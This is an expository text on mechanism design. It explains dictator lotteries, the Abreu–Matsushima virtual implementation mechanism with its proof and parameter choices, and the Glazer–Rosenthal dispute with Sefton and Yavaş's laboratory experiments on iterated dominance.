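Ordinary random dictatorship would not reveal what the planner needs to know. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes it as putting all the ballots in a hat, drawing one, and choosing the alternative ranked first on it. Nobody can gain by lying under this scheme, but in the Borda example agent 1 ranks a first in both states. Agent 1's ballot, if drawn, would select a after either report, so agent 1 would have no reason to be truthful about b and c. A dictator lottery has to make lying strictly worse than telling the truth, not just no better.

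A small change to random dictatorship meets that requirement. Gibbard mentions a proposal by Richard Zeckhauser to give each voter several ballots for their first choice, fewer for their second, fewer still for their third, and so on, and then draw one ballot at random. With three, two and one ballots, a voter's first, second and third choices get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Matsushima's 2002 paper uses the same probabilities for three outcomes. A voter who lists two outcomes in the wrong order moves probability from the one they prefer to the other.

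Another of Gibbard's schemes draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. If one agent's report decides between the two instead of a vote, that agent's first choice wins with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. For agent 1, who has only two types, an even simpler menu gives b after a report of θ and c after a report of θ′.

| Menu for agent 1 | Lottery after reporting θ | Gain from honesty |
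|---|---|---|
| First choice only | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Three, two and one ballots | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 0.167 |
| The construction in the proof | (0.633, 0.333, 0.033) | 0.3 |
| Better of a random pair | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.333 |
| b or c | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

The construction in the proof is the most general menu, but not the most powerful one in this case. The ballots and the random pair depend only on how an agent ranks the outcomes, so they can't distinguish utilities of (2, 1, 0) from (2, 1.5, 0). The choice between b and c works only because agent 1 has no other types. If an agent ranked b first, they would choose the same lottery as agent 1 does in θ.

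### When a tiny gain is enough

A gain of 0.003 is very small when agent 1's best and worst outcomes are 2 units apart. In theory its size does not matter, because deletion of strictly dominated strategies removes a message that is always worse, however small the difference. The agent also does not have to guess what the others will do, since the lottery depends on nobody else's report. Whether real people would respond to such small stakes is an empirical question.

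The lottery does not by itself solve the planner's problem. She could combine truthful reports of the agents' preferences to work out the outcome that the rule prescribes, and choose it with the remaining probability. But the reports would then affect the main decision as well as the lottery, and the agents would take that into account when reporting.

Suppose the planner tries this with the Borda count. She uses agent 1's menu with probability 0.01, and otherwise counts points using agent 1's reported ranking and the rankings of agents 2 and 3, which she already knows. In θ′, an honest report leads to c, which is worth 1 to agent 1, while a false report of θ leads to a, which is worth 2. By lying, agent 1 gains 0.99 in the main decision and loses 0.003 in the lottery. To make honesty better for agent 1 with the same menu, the planner would have to use the lottery about 77% of the time, and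 the result would no longer be close to the Borda rule.

The exact condition for honesty is easy to write down. Hold fixed all the other agents' messages and everything else that agent i says, and let p be the probability that the planner uses agent i's menu. Suppose that replacing a false report of agent i's preferences with the true one changes their expected utility by H through all the other parts of the mechanism. The total gain from honesty is then at least

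pγ + H.

Honesty is strictly best if this is positive for every lie and every combination of the other messages. Telling the truth must therefore never lower the agent's payoff elsewhere in the mechanism by pγ or more. In the failed attempt above, pγ was 0.003 and H was −0.99.

Gibbard's main theorem suggests that better tuning would not solve the problem. If a scheme turns ranked ballots into probabilities and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, it must be a random mixture of schemes in which only one voter's ballot counts and schemes that can produce only two fixed alternatives. Gibbard considered these mixtures "grossly defective" for making collective decisions. Dictator lotteries belong to this class, and the criticism would be fair if the planner used them for the whole decision. Abreu and Matsushima use them only to obtain information, and the planner needs another way to act on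 it.

Matsushima's 2002 paper shows what the planner gives up by asking each agent for only one report and using it to choose both the outcome and the dictator lottery. Each agent announces a state. With probability 1 − ε the planner follows the most common announcement, and with probability ε she picks an agent at random and gives them the dictator lottery for the state they announced. The paper makes the same assumptions about preferences and pure equilibria as Matsushima's work on majority-proof rules. With an odd number of agents, honesty is the unique equilibrium for small ε only if the rule always selects a Condorcet winner. In a comparison with any other lottery the rule might prescribe, a majority of agents like the Condorcet winner at least as much.

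The majority mechanism for the Borda example shows why other rules fail. In θ, agents 2 and 3 can outvote agent 1 to get c. Either of them would lose almost a whole unit of utility by switching to the truth, far more than the few thousandths they could gain from the lottery.

There are two ways to protect the small gain. Abreu and Matsushima base the main decision on additional reports and keep any other effect of an agent's report about their own preferences below pγ. Chen and colleagues let that report affect the main decision, but ensure that lying never improves that decision for the agent. Dictator lotteries then turn this weak preference for honesty into a strict one whenever the report affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues also attach the same fine to every lottery on the menu. This makes all the lotteries unattractive without changing how agents choose between them, because the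 planner should use the menu only when the agents have failed to agree on the truth.

### Scoring rules and fines

Dictator lotteries resemble the scoring rules that reward people for honest forecasts. A forecaster states a probability of rain and is paid according to the forecast and the weather. A well-designed rule gives the forecaster the highest expected payment for stating what they really believe. The spherical scoring rule does this by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the proof above, with the roles reversed. The probabilities come from the forecaster's beliefs and the payoffs from the rule, whereas in a dictator lottery the probabilities come from the planner and the payoffs from the agent's preferences. A scoring rule also needs an event that everyone can later observe, but a dictator lottery works even though nobody ever observes whether agent 1 really prefers b to c.

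To fine an agent for lying, the planner needs something to check the report against. She could compare agent 1's report with what agents 2 and 3 say about agent 1's preferences, but if those two were lying, she would be fining agent 1 for honesty. A dictator lottery needs no such check, because agents who lie about their own preferences receive a lottery they like less. Since this makes agents' reports about themselves reliable, the planner can then check their other statements against those reports and fine the false ones.

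## The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism step by step

The fines have to be small. The planner checks everyone's other statements partly against each agent's report of their own preferences. An agent could sometimes escape a fine by changing that report, and the dictator lottery gives them only a slight incentive not to. In the Borda example, this incentive is worth 0.003 to agent 1, while the main decision can be worth as much as 2. A fine below 0.003 won't deter anyone from lying about a decision of that size, so Abreu and Matsushima divide the decision into so many pieces that each is worth less than the fine.

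### The theorem

In 1992, Abreu and Matsushima proved a theorem about rules that assign a lottery over outcomes to each of finitely many states. With three or more agents, and under very weak restrictions on preferences, finite mechanisms can virtually implement every such rule in iteratively undominated strategies. That is, for every rule f and every ε > 0, some finite mechanism fully implements a rule that is ε-close to f. The same mechanisms also work for pure and mixed Nash equilibrium.

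The restrictions include the two that the lottery lemma requires. Sen and Abreu had to assume ordinality for their theorem, but here it holds automatically because a state is just a list of the agents' preferences.

### Delay in a game with two colours

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, describe the mechanism using a two-player game. Each player picks red or blue. If both pick red, each gets 480 points. If both pick blue, each gets 240, and if they pick different colours, they get nothing. The planner wants both to pick blue, although both would do better with red.

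She asks each player for a sequence of T choices instead of one. She compares the players' first choices, then their second choices, and so on, and awards 1/T of the original points for each pair. A player also pays a fine F if they choose red earlier in the sequence than the other player does. If both first choose red at the same place, both pay the fine.

Suppose T is 6 and F is 90, so that a pair of reds is worth 80 points to each player. Compare any sequence that starts with red to the same sequence with its first red changed to blue. If the other player starts with red, the change loses 80 points but avoids the fine of 90. If the other player starts with blue, the change turns a mismatch into a pair of blues, worth 40 points, and cannot increase the fine. Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated.

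Once each player knows that the other will start with blue, the same comparison rules out red in second place, then third, and so on to the end. Only the all-blue sequence is left, and nobody pays the fine. With T = 4 the argument fails at the first step, because a pair of reds is worth 120 points and a player would rather pay the fine of 90 than give it up. In general, the argument works whenever F exceeds 480/T, so even a tiny fine is enough if the planner makes T large enough.

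In this game the planner knows she wants blue, but in an implementation problem she does not know which reports are true, so the agents have to supply the target.

### The messages and the outcome

Each agent i sends a message with K + 1 parts:

mᵢ = (mᵢ⁰, mᵢ¹, …, mᵢᴷ).

In the first part, mᵢ⁰, agent i reports their own preferences. In each of the other K parts, they report the whole profile, meaning everyone's preferences, so an honest agent gives the same profile K times. All agents send their complete messages simultaneously, so "earlier" and "later" reports refer only to positions in the list.

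The planner then makes one random draw to decide which part of the messages to use.

| What the planner carries out | Probability | Reports that determine it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator lottery for agent i | ε/n for each of the n agents | Agent i's report of their own preferences |
| Piece h of the main decision | (1 − ε)/K for each of the K pieces | Every agent's h-th report of the whole profile |

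The planner settles the h-th piece by near-unanimity. If at least n − 1 agents give the same profile in their h-th report, she carries out the outcome that f prescribes for that profile. Otherwise she carries out a fixed default outcome. Each piece is a small chance of deciding the whole outcome, not a part of a divisible good. If the main decision is where to build a bridge, the h-th piece is the chance that the h-th reports will decide the location of the entire bridge.

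The agents' reports about themselves form the reference profile m⁰ = (m₁⁰, …, mₙ⁰). The planner looks for the earliest place in the list at which any agent's report of the whole profile differs from m⁰. All agents whose reports differ from m⁰ at that place pay the first-deviator fine, ξ, but those who differ only later do not. Each agent also pays a much smaller fine, η, for each of their K reports that differs from m⁰. For now, both fines are amounts of utility that the planner can subtract directly, as she could if the agents paid in money.

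In the Borda example, the only profiles are θ and θ′, and agents 2 and 3 have one type each, so the planner already knows their preferences. Agent 1's report alone therefore determines the reference profile, and all of ε can go to agent 1's menu. At least two of the three agents always agree on a profile, so the planner never needs the default outcome.

Suppose the state is θ, where the rule prescribes a, and agent 1 reports honestly throughout. Agents 2 and 3 both prefer c, which they can get by reporting θ′. Let ε be 0.01, K be 1,001 and ξ be 0.002. If agents 2 and 3 both plan to report θ′ in all 1,001 places, they would get c in every piece, but both would be first deviators and pay 0.002 each.

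Agent 2 can do better by reporting θ in place 1 and θ′ in every later place. The first piece then goes to a instead of c, and agent 2 loses about 0.001. But agent 3 is now the only first deviator, so agent 2 saves 0.002. Agent 3 can respond by waiting until place 3 to lie, agent 2 by waiting until place 4, and so on. Neither wants to be the first to lie, so this continues until both report θ in every place.

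If agents 2 and 3 could sign a binding agreement, they would both gain by lying throughout, since getting c instead of a is worth 0.99 to each and the fine is only 0.002. The theorem assumes that agents choose their messages separately, so it does not apply if they can make enforceable agreements.

### The proof, round by round

Let θ be the true state, θᵢ agent i's true type, γ the smallest gain from a true report in any agent's lottery menu, and D the largest difference in any agent's utility between two outcomes.

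The first round removes false reports about oneself. Take any message in which mᵢ⁰ is false, and change only that part to θᵢ. The main decision stays the same, because it depends only on the other K parts of the messages. Agent i gains at least εγ/n from the dictator lottery. The change may alter the reference profile and so expose agent i to fines, but these cannot exceed ξ + Kη in total. The honest version is therefore strictly better, whatever the other agents say, if

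εγ/n > ξ + Kη.

Large fines could give agents a reason to lie about their own preferences at this step. Suppose the fine in the Borda example were 0.01, and agent 1 intended to report the false profile θ throughout the list when the true state was θ′. Agent 1 could make the reference profile match those lies by also claiming to have the preferences of state θ. Agent 1 would lose 0.003 in the lottery but might save 0.01 in fines.

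The next K rounds remove lies from the profile reports, one place at a time. Suppose earlier rounds have removed every message with a false own report or with a lie in the first h − 1 places. The reference profile is then θ. If agent i lies in place h of a remaining message, changing only that report to the truth gives a message that is still available, because earlier rounds removed only messages with lies in earlier reports.

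If another agent also lies in place h, the change means that agent i is no longer a first deviator. Agent i's later lies don't affect this fine, because someone else has already lied in place h. Agent i saves the fine ξ, and also saves η by telling one lie fewer. The change affects at most one piece of the main decision, which the planner uses with probability (1 − ε)/K, so agent i loses at most (1 − ε)D/K from it. Agent i gains overall if K exceeds D/ξ.

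If nobody else lies in place h, the other n − 1 agents all report θ, and near-unanimity gives f(θ) in that piece whatever agent i reports. Before the change, agent i was the only first deviator and paid ξ. Afterwards, agent i pays at most ξ, but may still pay all of it, because agent i may lie again in place h + 1 before anyone else does. Without η, the two messages would then give agent i the same payoff, which strict dominance does not allow. With η, the changed message is better by at least η.

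The lie in place h is therefore strictly dominated in both cases. After K + 1 rounds only one message remains for each agent, consisting of their true type followed by K copies of θ. Nobody pays a fine, and the outcome is the lottery

(1 − ε)f(θ) + (ε/n)[y₁(θ₁) + … + yₙ(θₙ)],

where yᵢ(θᵢ) is the dictator lottery for agent i's true type. This is the nearby rule that the mechanism exactly implements, and the planner can bring it as close to f as she likes by reducing ε. Since each agent has only one message left, the honest messages are also the only Nash equilibrium, with or without randomisation.

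Every step of the proof uses expected utility. An agent loses less than D/K by being honest in one piece because agents weigh a change in the outcome in exact proportion to its probability.

The proof requires agents to reason that others will not send dominated messages, that others reason the same about them, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds. It does not require them to share any particular prior beliefs. Kunimoto (2013), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Almost Complete Information*, uses this to strengthen the theorem. Abreu and Matsushima assumed a fixed, finite description of what agents might believe about one another. Kunimoto shows that with at least three agents the result does not depend on that description, and that it extends to settings where information is only almost complete.

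Kunimoto contrasts this with Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely's result about undominated Nash equilibria, in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Mechanisms that rely on these equilibria to implement non-monotonic rules are fragile in the same way as Moore and Repullo's sequential mechanisms. On this comparison, accepting a small error in the outcome protects the planner against small errors in her assumptions about what agents know.

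### Setting the parameters

The planner has to choose the four numbers in the right order. She first sets ε according to her tolerance for wrong outcomes, which fixes the lottery gain at εγ/n. She then chooses ξ below the lottery gain, K above D/ξ, and finally η small enough that ξ + Kη is less than the lottery gain. Each choice leaves the earlier conditions satisfied, so suitable numbers exist for every ε.

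In the Borda example, an ε of 0.01 gives a lottery gain of 0.003. If ξ is 0.002 and D is 2, K must exceed 1,000. The planner can set K at 1,001 and η at half a millionth, so that the small fines add up to about 0.0005 at most. The largest total fine is then about 0.0025, which is still below 0.003. When everyone is honest, she chooses a with probability 0.996 in state θ and c with probability 0.993 in state θ′. (The error is smaller than ε because the dictator lottery itself sometimes gives the right outcome.)

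Reducing the error requires more reports.

| ε | Lottery gain | First-deviator fine ξ | Smallest K above D/ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1,001 |
| 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 2,001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 10,001 |

Halving ε halves the lottery gain, so the planner must halve the fine and double the number of pieces. K must exceed D/ξ, and the fine ξ must be smaller than the lottery gain, so K must exceed nD/(εγ). A smaller γ therefore also requires more pieces. For example, γ fell to about 0.018 when agent 1 might also have utilities of (2, 1.5, 0). With that γ, an ε of 0.01 would require more than 11,000 reports.

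The mechanism is finite, as the theorem requires, but large. With K = 1,001, agents 2 and 3 each have 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible messages, a number with 302 digits. Nobody could check them all by hand, but an agent who understands the mechanism has only one thing to write down.

These numbers are upper bounds from a general proof, and a planner who knows her specific problem can improve on them. The proof uses D, the largest difference between any two outcomes, but she can replace it with the most an agent can lose by being honest in a single piece. In the Borda example this is 1 instead of 2, because agent 1 already prefers the right outcome in θ and would gain only 1 from having a instead of c in θ′. This halves the number of reports. A better menu helps even more, since the simple choice between b and c raises the lottery gain from 0.003 to 0.01, which lets ξ rise to 0.009. With both improvements,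 about 110 reports are enough.

Heavy penalties can make the procedure shorter still. Maskin and Sjöström describe a mechanism by Sjöström for dividing up goods, in which each agent reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours. One round of deletion removes lies about oneself, and a second leads everybody to match what their neighbours say about themselves. In such economies a planner can threaten to leave someone with nothing, but Abreu and Matsushima's planner may not be able to. If she cannot take money from the agents, all her rewards and punishments have to come out of the small probability she has set aside. Her fines then can't be much larger than ε, so she has to split the main decision, which has almost all of the probability, into many pieces.

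Chen and colleagues' finite mechanism needs fewer reports, since each agent reports only their own preference and one preference profile, but it applies only to monotonic rules. *Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) shows that if the planner has money and agents also avoid weakly dominated strategies, she can keep the chain of small fines and eliminate the error ε.

### Fines paid in probability

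The planner may be unable to collect money, perhaps because the participants have none or because payments would be inappropriate, as in a jury's verdict. She can then fine an agent by making an outcome the agent dislikes slightly more likely.

To do this, she sets aside a small probability δ for each agent i. If the random draw falls on it, she carries out a good lottery for that agent if they owe no fine, and a bad lottery if they do. The fine is then worth δ times the difference between the agent's utilities from the two lotteries. (She can collect the tiny fines η in the same way, with a much smaller probability.)

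Everybody lives with the same outcome, so a fine on one agent also affects the others. Kunimoto deals with this by assuming quasi-transferability. This condition requires that each agent i have a good lottery and a bad lottery such that, in every state, agent i strictly prefers the good one and every other agent weakly prefers the bad one.

The proof above needs the second property when agent i is the only one lying in place h. If agent i tells the truth there instead, the first deviator may be someone who lies later in the list. Agent i would have less reason to be honest if that person's fine also hurt agent i.

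The Borda example satisfies the condition. For each agent, the good lottery gives their first choice for certain, and the bad lottery is a coin toss between the other two outcomes. The table shows the change in everyone's utility when the bad lottery replaces the good one, before multiplying by δ.

| Who pays the fine | Change of outcome | Agent 1 in θ | Agent 1 in θ′ | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
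| Agent 1 | a becomes b or c | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Agent 2 | c becomes a or b | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | b becomes a or c | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Each fine hurts the agent who pays it by 1.5δ and never hurts anyone else. But some fines help other agents, which matters in the first round of the proof. By lying about their own preferences, agent 1 might escape one fine and also cause agents 2 and 3 to pay theirs. In either state, one of those two fines would benefit agent 1 by 1.5δ. Agent 1 could therefore gain 2ξ from lying instead of ξ, so a fine of 0.002 would be too large for a lottery gain of 0.003.

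The planner could reduce ξ to 0.0012 by setting δ to 0.0008. By the general formula, K must then be at least 1,667. If everyone is honest, the probabilities set aside for fines give each agent a 0.0008 chance of their first choice.

A convenient general method is to use a total probability of ε for the dictator lotteries and ε² for the fines. The lottery gain is then proportional to ε and the temptation to falsify the reference profile is proportional to ε², so the gain is larger when ε is small enough. Although this simplifies the proof, it makes the mechanism very long. In the Borda example with ε = 0.01, the first-deviator fine would be worth only 0.00005, and K would have to exceed 40,000.

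Quasi-transferability is easy to satisfy when the outcomes include something like money that the planner can take from one agent and give to another. It can fail in other settings. If two committee members have identical preferences in some state, any lottery that is worse for one is worse for the other, so the planner cannot fine one without hurting both. Kunimoto concedes that the assumption is "by no means innocuous".

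### Why the proof needs a third agent

With three or more agents, a lone liar cannot change the outcome under the near-unanimity rule. With two, the planner must choose an outcome for each pair of conflicting reports, and the liar may prefer that outcome to the right one. The first-deviator fine does not solve this problem, because an agent who tells the truth in place h but lies in place h + 1 may still pay it.

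The proof still works for two agents if the planner can find a suitable outcome z for each pair of conflicting reports. When agent 1 reports θ′ and agent 2 reports θ, agent 1 must like z no better than f(θ) in state θ, and agent 2 must like z no better than f(θ′) in state θ′. A lone liar then never loses in the main decision by switching to the truth, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Maskin and Sjöström derive the same kind of requirement for Nash implementation. The two-colour game satisfies it because players get nothing from a mismatch, but the earlier example with opposed favourites doesn't satisfy it even approximately.

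Another approach does not rely on agreement between the agents. The mechanism in *Correlated equilibrium implementation* works with two agents, provided that the planner can use money and the rule is monotonic. Each agent reports the full state twice. The planner draws an ordered pair of agents at random, possibly the same agent twice. She then carries out the rule for the state in one agent's second report, unless the other's first report about their own preferences challenges it. An agent pays a fine of more than twice the largest possible difference in utility between outcomes if another agent challenges their report. The planner never needs to know which of two agents has broken with a consensus, but the fines she threatens are large.

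### Rules that allow several outcomes

The 1992 theorem covers rules that prescribe one outcome or lottery in each state, but some rules allow several. For example, without the alphabetical tie-break, the Borda count would allow a, b and c in state θ, since each has 3 points. Full implementation of such a rule requires every allowed outcome to result from some equilibrium, and every equilibrium to give an allowed outcome. For the virtual version, Maskin and Sjöström call two such rules ε-close if, in every state, one can pair their outcomes so that the two outcomes in each pair are less than ε apart.

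The mechanism has to make all three outcomes possible even though each agent has a different favourite. An equal lottery over a, b and c fails because it is not close to any of the three. Letting one agent choose also fails, because agent 1, for example, would always choose a.

One way to adapt the proof is to ask each agent to also report a selection, which is a list giving one allowed outcome for each state. If at least n − 1 agents name the same selection, the planner uses it in all K pieces. Otherwise she uses a fixed one. The earlier proof works for each selection, so all surviving profile reports are true. The selection reports also survive, because an agent's choice of selection makes no difference when the others all agree. If the agents in state θ all name a selection with b for that state, none of them can change the result alone, and b is close to an equilibrium outcome. Even if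 they name different selections, the result is close to a, b or c.

Ritesh Jain and Michele Lombardi developed the general theory of this case. In a 2018 draft, they modified Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism for rules with several outcomes, assuming quasi-transferability and using only finite mechanisms. Their 2019 theorem on bounded mechanisms also covers such rules and holds for both rationalizable strategies and Nash equilibrium. Their 2021 extension to preferences that are only nearly common knowledge also needs only a finite mechanism.

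## Do people follow long chains of dominance? The Glazer–Rosenthal dispute and the experiments

In the Borda example, agents 2 and 3 have to work through about a thousand rounds of deletion before they can conclude that honesty is best in every place. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) doubted that people would follow so long an argument to its end. *Econometrica* published Abreu and Matsushima's article in September 1992 and printed Glazer and Rosenthal's four-page objection, *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, in November, followed by a four-page reply.

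### A planner who wants the worse outcome

Their example is the game with two colours, in which the planner wants both players to choose blue for 240 points each, although they would each earn 480 if both chose red. Red is also the safer choice, because against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either colour, it earns 240 points on average and blue earns 120. Before testing any mechanism, Sefton and Yavaş had 12 pairs play the game once, and 22 of the 24 players chose red.

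Both sides in the dispute discussed a mechanism with 100 pieces. A pair of reds in one piece is then worth 4.8 points to each player, so a fine of 5 points is large enough in theory. Two players who ignored the fine and chose red every time would earn 475 points each, but the theory predicts that players will choose blue every time and earn 240 each.

The objection has four premises:

1. The mechanism leaves only one prediction, blue in every place, but a unique prediction can still be an implausible one.
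2. Reaching that prediction takes one round of deletion for each piece, which makes 100 rounds.
3. Each round turns on a small difference in payoffs. With a fine of 5 points, a player who escapes it by giving up one pair of reds gains 0.2 points.
4. The players can see another outcome that is much better for both of them.

Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", an outcome that stands out so clearly that people expect each other to aim for it.

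### One more blue each time

The second premise can be checked by arithmetic. Suppose there are T pieces, a pair of reds is worth R = 480/T, a pair of blues is worth B = 240/T, and the fine F is larger than R. The opponent chooses blue in the first s places and red in the rest.

A player whose first red comes no later than the opponent's has to pay the fine. The best they can do is copy the opponent exactly, which earns

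sB + (T − s)R − F.

A player whose first red comes later than the opponent's avoids the fine but misses at least one pair of reds. At best, this earns

sB + (T − s − 1)R.

The second amount is larger by F − R, so the best reply to an opponent who switches after s blues is to switch after s + 1. The best reply to an opponent who never switches is to never switch either.

A player who expects the opponent to choose red throughout should therefore start with one blue. A player who expects the opponent to have worked that out should start with two blues, and so on. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) point out in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* that there is no shortcut. Any sequence that starts with blue is the best reply to the same sequence with red in first place. The first round of deletion can therefore remove only the sequences that start with red, and each later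 round fixes the color of only one more place.

A player only has to be rational to choose blue in the first position. To choose it in the second, they must also know that the opponent is rational, and to choose it in the third, they must also know that the opponent knows that they are rational. If the player's own rationality counts as the first level, choosing blue in every position requires as many levels as there are pieces, so with 100 pieces the last level has 99 nested instances of "knows that".

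Each step benefits a player who takes it alone, but if both players delay their switch by one place, a pair of reds becomes a pair of blues and each player loses 240/T points. The only exception is the last step, which rids both of the fine.

### Abreu and Matsushima's reply

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that iterated strict dominance uses only conventional decision theory. The players don't have to guess which of several equilibria the others have in mind.

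This defends each step, but Glazer and Rosenthal were worried about the number of steps. Each deletion after the first is justified only if the player is sure that the opponent has made all the earlier ones. Suppose that, with 100 pieces and a fine of 5, a player thinks the opponent will either choose blue throughout or choose blue once and then red 99 times. The second sequence is not dominated, so a rational opponent could choose it. The player should then choose blue throughout only if the chance that the opponent will do so is above about 66%. This is almost the same as in the original game without the mechanism, where a player should choose blue only if the chance that the opponent will do so is above two thirds. The small fine therefore hardly changes what a doubtful player should do, but it works by giving players a reason to be sure that the opponent will choose blue throughout.

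The second part of the reply concerns paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality, which arise when players move in turn and reason backwards from the end of the game. If a player sees an opponent make a move that no rational opponent would make, it is unclear what the player should expect next, because the reasoning that ruled out the move assumed that everyone was rational. Abreu and Matsushima pointed out that players in their mechanism send their messages simultaneously, so nobody has to interpret a surprising message before choosing their own. This is a good defence of the theory's consistency, but people may still fail to follow the reasoning.

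They also argued that a planner could explain the mechanism to the people using it. Sefton and Yavaş reply that an explanation works only if each player believes it has convinced the other players too. In this game, the planner can also hardly recommend the all-blue sequence as a way to make money, since the players would earn more if they both ignored her.

With no data on either side, Abreu and Matsushima wrote that their "gut instinct is that our mechanism will not fare poorly" in an experiment.

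### Four, eight and twelve pieces

Sefton and Yavaş ran two experiments at Pennsylvania State University in 1993 and 1994, with 90 subjects in each. They thought 100 choices were too many for people to make and score by hand, so they used 4, 8 and 12 pieces, with a separate session of 30 subjects for each number of pieces. The subjects played one practice round and then 14 rounds for cash, with a new anonymous opponent every time. They earned an average of $12.60 in the first experiment and $13.80 in the second.

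The first experiment used Glazer and Rosenthal's game, which Sefton and Yavaş call Game I, with a fine of 90 points. In theory the mechanism should have worked with 8 and 12 pieces but not necessarily with 4. Sefton and Yavaş kept the fine below 120 points because a larger one would have made blue the safer choice even in a game with a single piece, and they could not have credited any success to splitting the decision.

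The results were almost the reverse of the prediction. In the last seven rounds with 8 or 12 pieces, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue. With 4 pieces, blue became more common as the session went on, and in the last round 29 of the 30 subjects chose it for every piece.

Most subjects chose blue for a while, then switched to red and never went back. About three quarters of the sequences had this form in the first round, and more than 97% did in the last seven. In all three sessions, subjects switched after three or four blues on average. The number of blues did not differ significantly between sessions, so their share of the sequence fell as the sequence got longer. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people follow the dominance argument for only about four steps.

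Other experiments give similar numbers. Katok and colleagues cite work by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, whose subjects mostly played the equilibrium in games that could be solved with one or two rounds of deletion, but played it much less often when a game needed three. They also cite Rosemarie Nagel's survey of "beauty contest" games, in which everyone names a number and the winner is the person closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. People apply a limited number of rounds in these games too, though they apply more as they gain experience.

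Limited depth of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because subjects in the session with 4 pieces had no dominated sequences to delete. In that session, a pair of reds was worth more than the fine, so the best reply to any sequence was an identical one. Yet 97% of the sequences there included at least one blue, the same proportion as with 8 pieces and slightly more than with 12.

A simpler explanation is that the subjects were unsure when their opponents would switch. The table shows how many points a player gains or loses by choosing blue one more time before switching to red.

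| | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent switches earlier than the player | −120 | −60 | −40 |
| Opponent switches at the same place | −30 | +30 | +50 |
| Opponent switches later | +60 | +30 | +20 |

(If the extra blue completes an all-blue sequence and the opponent's sequence is also all blue, the player saves the fine as well and gains another 90 points.)

With 4 pieces, a player who never expects to be the later of the two to switch should add a blue if more than a third of opponents will hold out longer. The threshold is lower for the final step, where a player with three blues should add the fourth if more than one opponent in six will choose blue throughout. A group of cautious players can therefore gradually reach the all-blue outcome even though the theory does not require it.

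With 8 pieces, an extra blue increases a subject's payoff only if fewer than a third of opponents switch earlier. If a third of the group switch after three blues or fewer, a subject who understands the game perfectly has no reason to go beyond four. We therefore can't tell from the average switching point which subjects failed to see the next step and which saw it but doubted that others would.

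The subjects also did not lose money by falling short of the prediction. Two players who both switched after four blues earned 270 points each with 8 pieces and 310 with 12, more than the 240 each would have earned by playing blue throughout.

### When the planner and the players want the same thing

Game I is a strange task for a planner, because the players do better without her. For their second experiment, Sefton and Yavaş chose a game in which both players did best if both chose blue, but red was safer. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that people tend to settle on red in this game, so a mechanism that led them to blue would have been useful. Neither side in the 1992 dispute doubted that the mechanism could do this. The fine was 160 points, which in theory was again large enough with 8 and 12 pieces but not with 4.

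| Share of sequences that were entirely blue | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces | 29 of 30 in the last round | 43% over 14 rounds |
| 8 pieces | Very few | 11 of 30 in the first round, none in the last |
| 12 pieces | Very few | 38% over 14 rounds |

The results of Game II fit the theory better in one respect. Subjects chose more blues with 12 pieces than with 8, both in number and as a share of the sequence, so cutting the game into smaller pieces seemed to strengthen the mechanism. But 4 pieces produced slightly more complete compliance than 12. With 8 pieces, subjects who had started by choosing blue throughout stopped doing so as they gained experience, although all blue was the best outcome for everybody and the only one that survives iterated deletion.

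Each of these figures comes from a single group of 30 people who kept playing one another. If a few players switch to red early, the rest learn to do the same, so chance can affect the results of the whole session. The difference between 8 and 12 pieces in Game II might therefore be due more to the groups than to the number of pieces. Later results from several groups playing the same game suggest this is a real possibility.

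### Moving in turn

Jacob Glazer, one of the two original critics, proposed a remedy with Motty Perry in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction* (1996). It keeps most of Abreu and Matsushima's construction but makes the agents report one after another, with every report public. In each of the first K stages, every agent reports the whole preference profile. The agents report their own preferences only in a final stage, and these reports determine the dictator lotteries and the reference profile. The planner then fines the last agent who departed from the reference profile, whereas Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism fines the first.

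The proof works backwards from the last agent to move in the final stage. By lying, this agent loses at least εγ/n in the dictator lottery and can save at most the fine ξ. If ξ is below εγ/n, this agent tells the truth, and so does everyone who moves before them in that stage. The reference profile is therefore true.

If the last agent to move in stage K lies, that agent will be the last deviator and will pay ξ, since everything afterwards will be honest. The lie can gain at most D/K, because it affects only one piece of the decision. Honesty is therefore better if D/K is less than ξ. The same argument then applies to each earlier move, back to the beginning. An agent who is already bound to pay the fine may be indifferent about lying again, but that can happen only after somebody has lied, and nobody lies on the path that the proof establishes.

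With three or more agents, this virtually implements the same rules as before. It needs only one kind of fine, since the tiny fine η is no longer necessary. Glazer and Perry also argue that, in practice, a planner often can't keep reports secret, especially when the agents want to reveal them, but she can always commit to publishing each one as it arrives.

They also considered backward induction more intuitive than iterated deletion. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, gave this idea a formal basis. They proved that for games that iterated deletion can solve, finding the surviving strategies is equivalent to finding the backward induction outcome of some game with sequential moves. Players can see from the order of moves which comparison to make first, but they can't see this from a table of simultaneous strategies.

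The sequential mechanism, however, brings back a problem that Abreu and Matsushima had avoided, because agents can now see one another do things that the theory rules out. Robert Rosenthal, who wrote the 1992 critique with Glazer, had argued in 1981 that a small chance of a mistake at each move can add up to a large effect in a long sequential game.

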